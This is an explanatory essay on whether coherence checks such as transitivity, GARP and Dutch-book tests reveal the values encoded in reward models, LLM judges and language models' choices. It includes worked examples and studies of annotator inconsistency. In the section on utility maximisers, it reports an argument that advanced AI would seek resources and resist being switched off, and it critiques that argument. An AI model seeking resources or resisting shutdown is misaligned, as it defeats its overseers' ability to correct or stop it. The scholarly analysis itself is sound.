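# Whether coherence checks reveal the values a learned reward model encodes

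## What is a learned reward model, and what could it mean for one to encode values?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers train it on records of people choosing between pairs of responses. They use its scores to train a language model or to rank that model's outputs. Because the scores are based on human choices, researchers often treat them as a record of human values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), for example, describes the standard procedure as training a reward model on human preferences "to encode 'human values' into its rewards".

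A coherence check tests whether such a system's scores or choices are consistent with each other, without comparing them to an answer key. A system that ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A would fail. What a pass would reveal about values depends on which kind of system was tested and what "encode" means, and researchers use both "learned reward model" and "encode" loosely.

### From comparisons to a score

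Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. Traditionally, a designer wrote the rule for the reward by hand. This is hard for a task like helping around a house, and the rule can leave loopholes. For example, an agent might quit a game early to avoid losing points. An alternative is to infer the objective from comparisons between behaviours, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Most later work learns a reward model first and then trains the system on it, so researchers can study the reward model by itself.

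Training a reward model for a language model starts with preference data. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the dataset records it as chosen and the other as rejected.

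To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the text. Call that number r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices. If the two responses score r1 and r2, then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Suppose the Rayleigh response scores 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

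Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the choices in the dataset. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20, and it would have been 1.70 if the annotator had picked the vague response. The penalty has no term for honesty or helpfulness and is calculated only from the network's probabilities and the annotator's choice.

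The last step puts the scores to use. The simplest way is to generate many responses, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the language model on those. Reinforcement learning instead raises the model's average score while charging it for drifting from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from π_ref. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution to this problem. In this notation, the ideal trained model reweights the starting model's probabilities by reward, multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is one.

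### A scorer, a judge and a chooser

The network just described gives each response a separate numerical score. Because numbers have a fixed order, its ranking of responses to any one prompt cannot contain a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A, whatever the network has learned.

A judge, by contrast, is a language model that reads both responses side by side and writes a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" or a generative reward model. Its verdict can depend on which response comes first, and its verdicts on three pairs can be inconsistent with one another. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that with the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the order of presentation affected more than 96% of the instructions tested. With GPT-4-Turbo, some verdicts were inconsistent even where order made no difference. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026)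 found milder problems, using texts that teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them. Order mattered mostly for close pairs. Most of the inconsistencies look more like indecision than conflicting values, because they were near-ties rather than cycles, with A level with B and B level with C, but A not level with C.

The remaining object is a language model's own choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two descriptions of the state of the world and made them answer only "A" or "B", a format called forced choice. One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot"; another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models were not rating responses or predicting an annotator's verdict. *Utility Engineering* warns that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

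The tilting formula shows why the warning is sound. With β = 1, a score advantage of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the Rayleigh response by about 4.5. If the starting model gave the vague response nine times as often as the Rayleigh response, the perfectly trained model would still give it about twice as often. A language model can therefore give the lower-scoring response more often even when nothing has gone wrong in training.

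Real training also falls short of that ideal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested language models tuned on human preferences and found that most gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets, where guessing would get 50%. The models were also well below the accuracy that the paper calculated for perfect optimisation.

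A single network can both produce responses and judge them, and the two roles can favor different responses. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model with 7 billion parameters to rank pairs of responses in two ways: by its verdicts as a judge, and by how much training had raised the probability of each response. The two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten much larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking each to produce something that met a criterion and then asking it whether the product did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when the task was to give a valid example of a concept, but only 0.60 when it was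 to list true examples. These criteria concerned concepts, not values, so the result is evidence about the gap between producing and judging in general.

These systems differ even when they share training data. *RRC* (2026) built a scorer and a judge from the same small language model and the same labelled comparisons. The judge ranked responses significantly better, but using its verdicts as the reward in training brought only marginal gains. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models and language models on the same 1,000 pairs to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject produces bad behaviour well outside it. No language model came close to the reward model's result. A coherence result for one kind of system is therefore only weak evidence about how the others would do, though it is a reason to test them.

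### What "encodes values" might mean

Christian and colleagues report that, for the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". Someone might conclude that the reward model values love, but that could mean any of three things.

In a modest sense, a reward model encodes values if its scores predict human judgments. If it scores "Love" above another word as the name of the greatest thing ever, annotators shown both words would tend to pick "Love". Training aims at this, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) defines reward models as networks trained "to directly proxy human preferences". A researcher can test the claim on comparisons held back from training. But accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test set, and a set of ordinary chat exchanges may contain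 nothing like a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word.

Another reading is that the scores track some feature of the text, which might be honesty, length, or a broad family of words about relationships that includes "Love". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward scores have risen with response length, independently of content quality, since the first language-model applications. This happens because longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones in the preference data. This reading is compatible with the previous one, since a network that has learned to track length will predict people's choices fairly well wherever people pick the longer answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the annotator's culture and whatever the interface nudged them towards.

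The most ambitious reading is that the scores express something the system would pursue. This does not literally fit a reward model, which outputs a number and takes no actions. The claim would have to be about what a second system would bring about if it acted to make that number large. As the tilting formula showed, that depends on the starting model as well as on the reward. Mazeika and colleagues do make a claim this ambitious, but about language models, and they base it on the models' own choices.

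### Whether the comparisons measure preferences

All of these readings depend on the preference data. The score may reflect something about annotators' values if "Love" won because they value love, but not if they had no view and clicked anyway.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has skipped this step. Standard practice assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have shown that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues look for both effects in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one annotator saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a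 greeting in return, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, one annotator rated a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness under one wording and 0 under another.

The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the near-identical pairs they rated. Across all such pairs, the share was 20%, so the annotators who rated many of them must have been more consistent than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently, and attributed 57% of them to non-attitudes. But they sorted the cases largely by content, so the 57% partly reflects how many of the repeated exchanges were greetings.

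Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators who answer at random pull score differences towards zero, which weakens the signal of a value but doesn't create a new one. An annotator who picks A three times in four has a weak preference, and the formula sensibly represents it as a difference of 1.1. The more serious finding is that the inconsistency is systematic. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to disagree with themselves by 15 points. The paper leaves open whether such filtering yields a better reward model, and it accepts that the standard assumption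 is reasonable where one response is clearly better, as in the sky example.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test whether people reward what they say they care about. The 1,396 participants had stated how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and had then rated 29,347 responses. Features that were not in the survey, including length and formatting, were associated with high ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the seven qualities were. The ratings still reflected real preferences, along with reading habits that no one would list among their values. People who said a quality mattered a lot to them favoured responses from the AI models that other participants saw as strong on it, and people who asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight.

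Checking each annotator's answers for consistency cannot reveal that annotators are measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning on every occasion and under every wording, and so pass every consistency test.

### Stable preferences, and preferences for what

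Informally, preferences are coherent if they contain no cycles and don't reverse when someone rewords the question or swaps the order of the options. Representation theorems give the rules that choices must obey for a single set of numbers to describe them. A value interpretation is a hypothesis about what a reward model's scores or choices favour, and why. For example, one might hypothesise that a model favours thorough answers, or that it favours long ones.

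Suppose a reward model scores each response by its word count. Its preferences contain no cycles and are the same on every run. If the more thorough response is also the longer one in every available comparison, a preference for length and a preference for thoroughness both explain every choice, because more than one reward function can fit the same data. Testing whether the choices are consistent with each other can't distinguish the two explanations. Conversely, at least one thing a judge disfavours can be clear even when some of its preferences are unstable. It might change its verdict on close pairs whenever the order of the responses changes, but still reject every response that contains a threat.

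Whether a system has stable preferences is a separate question from which values those preferences express, and the two questions need different evidence. Repeating, rewording and reordering the comparisons helps test whether the preferences are stable. To tell whether a reward model favors thorough answers or just long ones, someone has to find a case where the two interpretations predict different scores, such as a long answer with no useful content.

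## What does a coherence check test, and what does passing one prove?

Coherence checks come from decision theory, the study of how choices relate to beliefs and preferences. Decision theorists state rules, called axioms, and prove which patterns of choice some utility function could have produced. If a system's answers obey the rules, at least one utility function of the relevant kind fits them, and if they break the rules, none does. Passing proves less than it may seem to, because usually a great many utility functions fit the answers, and some of them are absurd.

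### The axioms, and what it can cost to break one

The best-known axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. They cover preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the system either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A system can violate this even if it always picks something when it has to choose. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, gives the example of someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference once the dollar is added, they were not indifferent but had what Thornley calls a preferential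 gap.

Transitivity requires that a system which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Suppose each preference is strong enough to justify a $10 taxi. Starting in San Jose, the traveller pays $10 to reach San Francisco, $10 to reach Oakland and $10 to return to San Jose. They have lost $30, and the same preferences would lead them to repeat the trip. A trader can exploit any chooser with a preference cycle in the same way, by offering one swap at a time for a small fee. Philosophers call this a money pump. This simple version requires a chooser who takes each offer without looking ahead.

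Independence requires preferences between gambles to match preferences between their prizes. For example, a system that prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket should also prefer a coin toss for the train ticket to a coin toss for the bus ticket, if both win nothing on tails. Suppose it prefers the train ticket to the bus ticket but the bus gamble to the train gamble. A trader gives it the train gamble, and it pays a penny to switch to the bus gamble. If the coin lands heads, it wins a bus ticket and pays another penny to exchange it for the train ticket. If the coin lands tails, it wins nothing and has lost a penny. Either way, it would have been better off keeping the train gamble.

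Continuity requires that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C must be better than B, and another must be worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a system's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that justifications of the theory generally start with the preferences and calculate the utilities from them. These utilities summarise the system's choices, and the proof does not imply that the system contains them or looks them up when choosing.

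### Three theorems for a finite list of answers

The classical theorems assume that a researcher knows the system's preference in every possible comparison, but a tester has only a finite list of answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) brings together three representation theorems that apply to such lists and proposes using them to evaluate and train AI systems.

The simplest coherence check concerns probabilities. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can build a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a loss whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will not. A bettor using those probabilities would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, spending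 $1.20 to collect exactly $1. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of stakes, which here is 10 cents. A model that gave a 99% chance of rain in the Sahara and a 1% chance of dry weather would have an incoherence of zero, even though rain is rare there.

Afriat's theorem is about a chooser who has a budget, faces prices for several goods, and buys bundles of them, such as one apple and two pears. If the chooser takes one bundle when it could have afforded another, economists say that the first is revealed preferred to the second. The term also applies along chains, so if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A must have cost at least as much as B at the prices where the chooser took B. Afriat proved that purchases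 satisfy GARP if and only if a single utility function, continuous and rising with the quantity of each good, gives every chosen bundle the highest value the chooser could afford. That function can always be concave as well, which roughly means that extra units never become more valuable.

Suppose a chooser faces two sets of prices. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys one apple and two pears, written (1, 2). When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys (2, 1). It spends $5 each time.

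| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5, chosen | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5, chosen |

At the first prices, the chooser bought (1, 2) when (2, 1) cost a dollar less, so (1, 2) is revealed preferred to (2, 1). At the second prices, the chooser bought (2, 1) when (1, 2) was cheaper, so (2, 1) is also revealed preferred to (1, 2). The choices therefore violate GARP, which forbids choosing a bundle when one revealed preferred to it is strictly cheaper.

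A little algebra confirms that no utility function of Afriat's kind could rescue them. Afriat showed that if one exists, there must be a utility number u for each chosen bundle, and a positive number λ for each set of prices, such that moving from one chosen bundle to the other raises utility by no more than λ times the extra cost. Here the other bundle always costs $1 less, so

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂

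Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂). That is impossible when both λs are positive.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how badly the choices fail by relaxing the test until they pass. For a number e between 0 and 1, a bundle counts as revealed preferred to an alternative only if the alternative cost no more than e times what the chooser spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the choices pass. In this case, the chooser spent $5 each time and the alternative cost $4. For any e above 0.8, $4 is less than e × $5, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the two amounts are equal, so neither alternative counts as strictly cheaper and the choices pass. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists often interpret as the chooser wasting up to 20% of its budget.

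Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when the choices break GARP, if an alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen bundle. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties vanishingly unlikely, if the chooser spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income at which it is made. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the chooser. In the worked case, a trader who bought each bundle where it cost $4 and sold it to the chooser where it cost $5 would make $2 in total.

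The third theorem, which Echenique and Saito published in 2015, tests beliefs and preferences together. The chooser spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world and nothing otherwise. Suppose that in the first round, a rain claim costs 60 cents, a dry-weather claim costs 30 cents, and the chooser buys two rain claims and one dry claim. In the second round, the prices swap, the budget is ten times larger, and the chooser buys ten rain claims and twenty dry ones.

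These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second portfolio would have cost $12 in the first round, when the chooser had only $1.50. But no single forecast explains both purchases. If an extra dollar never becomes worth more as the chooser gets richer, buying extra rain claims at double the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, while the second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

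A tester can detect the clash from payoffs and prices alone by using Echenique and Saito's axiom. The tester pairs up payoffs so that the first in each pair is larger, and so that every state and every round appears equally often in first and second place. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the first claim by the price of the second. The axiom requires that the product of these ratios not exceed 1. Here, one pair sets a payoff of two in rain against one in dry weather, and the other sets twenty in dry weather against ten in rain. Each price ratio is 2, so the product is 4 and the purchases violate the axiom. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some set of probabilities and some concave utility function for money together explain them.

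### What "if and only if" guarantees

Each theorem holds in both directions. Anyone who maximises a utility function of Afriat's kind will satisfy GARP, so a violation proves that no such function fits. Conversely, if a set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is such a function that would have produced them. Once a set of answers has passed, no other test of the same answers can show that they fit no utility function. Many benchmarks lack this guarantee. For example, a tester who looks only for direct reversals between two bundles will miss a cycle that runs through five.

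The guarantee covers only the answers collected. A single purchase always satisfies GARP, and a system that passes on a hundred purchases may violate it on the next. The test can also be too easy to pass. In the apples and pears case, a violation requires each choice to land in the third of its budget line that is also affordable at the other prices. A chooser that picked a point at random on each line would pass eight times out of nine.

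In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) show that adding goods makes GARP easier to satisfy. In their example with two goods, about 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy it, and a third good raises this to about 95%. They prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed while the number of goods grows, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast, as long as relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying across goods. A violation requires the chooser to concentrate spending on goods that are cheaper at some other set of prices, and very few ways of dividing a budget among many goods do that.

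Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index in earlier tests with two goods, and suggests that richer tests might be more demanding. By Crawford and Tian's result, adding goods alone would make a test less demanding, so a richer test would also have to ask for many more purchases. A tester can find out how much a pass proves by running the same test on random choices.

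Even a demanding check leaves the utility function open. Suppose that at the first prices the chooser takes three apples and one pear, and at the second prices one apple and three pears. Each bundle was too expensive at the other prices, so the choices satisfy GARP. Writing a for apples and p for pears, all three of these utility functions explain them:

- the smaller of a + 2p and 2a + p
- the smaller of a + 2p and 2a + p + 1
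- the smaller of a + 2p + 1 and 2a + p

The first function gives both bundles a utility of 5, so a chooser with that function would be indifferent between them. The second gives the pear-heavy bundle 6 and the other 5, and the third reverses those numbers. The chooser has passed a complete test of rationality, but the results don't show which of the two bundles it would rather have. More purchases would rule out some candidates, though a later section explains why even unlimited data of some kinds can be consistent with more than one reward function.

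Andrews writes that a model that satisfies every axiom behaves as if it had definite beliefs and a definite utility function, but that "both could be terrible". Andrews presents coherence as one measurement alongside human feedback and accuracy tests.

The training proposal follows from the same theorems. Developers would generate choice problems automatically, collect the model's answers, calculate how far they fall short of coherence, and add that amount to the training loss. For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, or 0.2 in the first apples and pears case. For the weather claims, Andrews defines a similar index, which counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e. Both comparisons in the example stop counting once e falls to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. No one has to label any answers, and a penalty of zero guarantees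 that some utility function fits them, but does not determine which one.

*Revealed Rationality* contains no training run, though Andrews cites several papers in which other kinds of training made models more coherent. The worked case shows that a penalty for incoherence would teach a model to choose consistently, but not which goods to prefer. The model could bring the penalty to zero by buying more of whichever fruit is cheaper, or by spending everything on apples at any price. If the goods were medicine and lottery tickets, spending everything on lottery tickets would also bring it to zero.

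### Must a capable system look like a utility maximiser?

Some AI safety researchers have drawn a much larger conclusion from these theorems, that very advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs the argument as follows. A trader can exploit any agent that breaks the axioms. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and an exploitable system is not fully competent, so advanced AI will satisfy the axioms. People who make the argument often add that such a system would seek resources and resist being switched off.

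*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. It also notes that reinforcement learning builds in an objective through its reward, and warns that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty. Take any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

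U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the maximum at every step, so it maximises U perfectly. This works for a robot that only twitches and for the traveller circling the Bay Area, who can be described as strongly preferring a life of taxi rides in that order. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, states Shah's reasoning as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

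Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) argues that coherence arguments create pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee it. A more technical answer restricts what the utility function can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that moves through a series of states and cares only about the final one.

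For example, suppose an agent can finish in either Paris or Rome. It goes to Paris when it starts from Lyon and to Rome when it starts from Milan. If only the final city counts, the first choice means that Paris is at least as good as Rome, and the second means that Rome is at least as good as Paris, so the agent must be indifferent. If it also pays extra to make each choice, no utility function over final cities and remaining money can explain its behavior. Under Shah's construction, a utility function can explain it, because "Paris by way of Lyon" and "Paris by way of Milan" are different outcomes.

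*Coherence of Caches and Agents* argues that a researcher can check the values an agent assigns to intermediate positions when only the long-term result counts, because each position must then be worth as much as the best result the agent can reach from it. If rewards can arrive at any step, those values can be almost anything.

These answers show that coherence is a substantive requirement if a system cares about outcomes of a certain kind, but they do not show that advanced AI does. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post complained that people conflate two claims. One is that a utility function can represent a system, which is harmless. The other is that the system resembles a maximiser internally, or pursues the kind of resources that would make it frightening, which the theorems do not establish. The complaint seems right. Training that rewards results may well produce systems that care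 about results, but experiments, not representation theorems, would have to support that prediction. *Math for AI safety* itself says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

Thornley objects instead to the step from incoherence to exploitation. Thornley went through the theorems usually cited and found none proving that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links axioms to utilities and doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which concerns how an agent should act on what it observes, also involves dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness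 and transitivity.

Money pumps are meant to fill the gap, but Thornley thinks they fail to do so for completeness. The person with the egg and the album has no preference between the two, so they might swap the egg for the album. They also have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so they might then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. They would end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

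But they don't have to make both swaps. They can refuse anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, they would keep the album rather than trade it for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can plan ahead. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore avoid exploitation even though no utility function represents its preferences.

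One critic in the comments thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's plainly concern coherence. The same critic found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Thornley answered that no theorem implies even the modest claim under dispute, which is that every agent that does not maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

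Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model behaviour. Bales finds a different flaw in the argument, which concerns continuity. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or smaller still, violates continuity. Many people would call this agent foolish, but it never suffers a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. No one has produced a money pump against it.

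Thornley's distinction also affects how to interpret a coherence check, because a system with a preferential gap still has to answer a forced choice. Suppose it picks the egg over the album, the album over the egg plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg. A tester who reads each answer as a strict preference will record a cycle and call the system irrational, even though it only lacks a view on how the egg compares with the album. Asking each question many times would help, because a gap should produce split answers that barely change when the dollar is added.

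Moral philosophers face a similar question about how easily a utility function can be fitted. A function that assigns 0 to every lie and 1 to everything else reproduces a duty never to lie, even though such a duty looks like the opposite of maximising something. Being able to express a view in terms of utility is therefore a poor reason to think the view is about utility. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar discusses attempts to apply expected utility to duty-based ethics, and in a footnote mentions Isaacs's *Duty and Knowledge* (2014), remarking that even Isaacs does not endorse it.

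### Deciding what counts as the same option

Shah's construction can also defeat the budget test. The chooser broke GARP because a tester assumed that (1, 2) was the same bundle at both sets of prices. Suppose it made the first purchase on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and that fruit on Monday counts as a different good from fruit on Tuesday. Then neither day's bundle was for sale on the other day, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. The violation disappears and the index rises from 0.8 to 1, although the purchases haven't changed.

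A tester can also make the opposite mistake and describe the options in too little detail, so that sensible behaviour fails the check. Someone who picks coffee over wine at breakfast and wine over coffee at dinner has reversed a preference if the options are "coffee" and "wine". Almost anyone would say that the time of day belongs in the description. Adding too much detail, though, makes the check impossible to fail.

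A coherence check therefore tests something only after someone has decided how to describe the options, and the theorems don't specify how to do that. Andrews has to make such decisions to turn the theorems into tests. Andrews treats wording as irrelevant, so giving different answers to two wordings of the same problem counts as a violation. A model may still answer differently as a weather forecaster than as an economist, because each batch of questions assigns it one role and the test checks consistency only within the batch. Both decisions are reasonable, but each assumes which differences the system ought to ignore, and that assumption is already part of a value interpretation.

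Thornley's policy is a harder case. An agent that follows it may accept the egg minus a dollar if the full egg was never on offer, and refuse it if the full egg was. Those two answers conflict unless earlier offers count as part of the option. A reward model scores a prompt and response together, so the tester has to make a similar decision about prompts. If the model prefers one answer under the original wording of a question and the other under a paraphrase, the tester has found an inconsistency only if the two prompts ask for the same thing.

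## Which coherence checks can a reward model fail?

A reward model that gives each response a single score automatically passes any transitivity test on responses to one prompt. An untrained network with random weights would also pass, so passing shows only that the network outputs numbers.

A reward model can fail other checks. For example, its ranking of two responses may flip when someone rewords them, or stay the same when someone removes the question. The transitivity result still matters because the score has no cycles even when the preferences behind it do.

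### How one score represents people who disagree

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers each response to the next, and a majority prefers the last response to the first.

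A preference cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay, and three annotators rank a blunt response, a tactful one and a flattering one.

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blunt | tactful | flattering |
| 2 | tactful | flattering | blunt |
| 3 | flattering | blunt | tactful |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer the blunt response to the tactful one, 1 and 2 prefer the tactful one to the flattering one, and 2 and 3 prefer the flattering one to the blunt one. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because the blunt response would have to score higher than the tactful one, the tactful one higher than the flattering one, and the flattering one higher than the blunt one.

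Training produces scores anyway. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best satisfy this equation for each response i:

sum over j of P(i preferred to j) = sum over j of the share of annotators who preferred i to j

The equation means that the model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, though it may be wrong about individual pairs. It comes from setting the slope of the training penalty to zero. In the essay case, each response wins two-thirds of the votes in one comparison and one-third in the other. The totals are equal, so the scores are equal too, and the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, even though every annotator had a definite favourite.

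Scores can fail to match any annotator's ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five annotators have the first ranking in the table and the other two have the second. Solving the equations gives a score of 1.55 for the tactful response, 1.24 for the blunt one and 0 for the flattering one.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| tactful over blunt | 40% | 58% |
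| tactful over flattering | 100% | 82% |
| blunt over flattering | 60% | 78% |

The model ranks tactful first, blunt second and flattering third, a ranking that none of the annotators hold. It also puts tactful above blunt, although three of the five annotators prefer blunt. All five prefer the tactful response to the flattering one, which raises the tactful response's score above the blunt one's. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, some reward model could have reproduced all the majority preferences here, but standard training produced different scores. They also note that a language model trained hard on a reward model may settle on a response other than the one that beats every alternative by majority vote.

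They also show that if three or more annotators rank the responses at random, with some responses more likely than others to come near the top, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A cycle can be almost certain even when few sets of three responses form one. If three annotators are equally likely to produce any ranking, only one set in 18 forms a cycle, but 30 responses contain 4,060 such sets, so about 226 of them would be cyclic on average. Real annotators agree more than random ones, especially about bad responses, which makes cycles rarer.

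If a reward model ranks tact above bluntness, researchers can't conclude that most annotators do, because the ranking may be a compromise that the training formula produced.

### Judges can contradict themselves

A language model that compares two responses directly doesn't score each one, so its verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of three such judges, all now superseded, on sets of three answers to questions that call for long answers. They excluded sets in which the first two verdicts had already ruled out a cycle, for example because B had beaten both A and C. In the remaining sets, GPT-4o produced a cycle 4.7% of the time, Llama-4-Scout 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash 15.3%. A judge that flipped a coin would produce a cycle in half of these sets, so all three did much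 better than chance.

GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, was hardly better than the other two at predicting what people preferred. It agreed with the human choice in 69% of pairs and the others agreed in 68%, even though their violation rates were about three times as high. Jahan and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model that adds up the weighted differences between two answers on nine qualities. It too agreed with people in 68% of pairs, and its preferences cannot form a cycle because it in effect gives each answer a single score.

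However, the model had an odd weight of −0.31 for relevance to the question, so if two answers had the same ratings on everything else, it would score the less relevant one higher. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers tend to get high relevance ratings, but that human readers tend to choose the other answer. Alternatively, relevance may overlap so much with qualities such as completeness that its separate weight means little. The model's perfect transitivity does not help to decide between these explanations.

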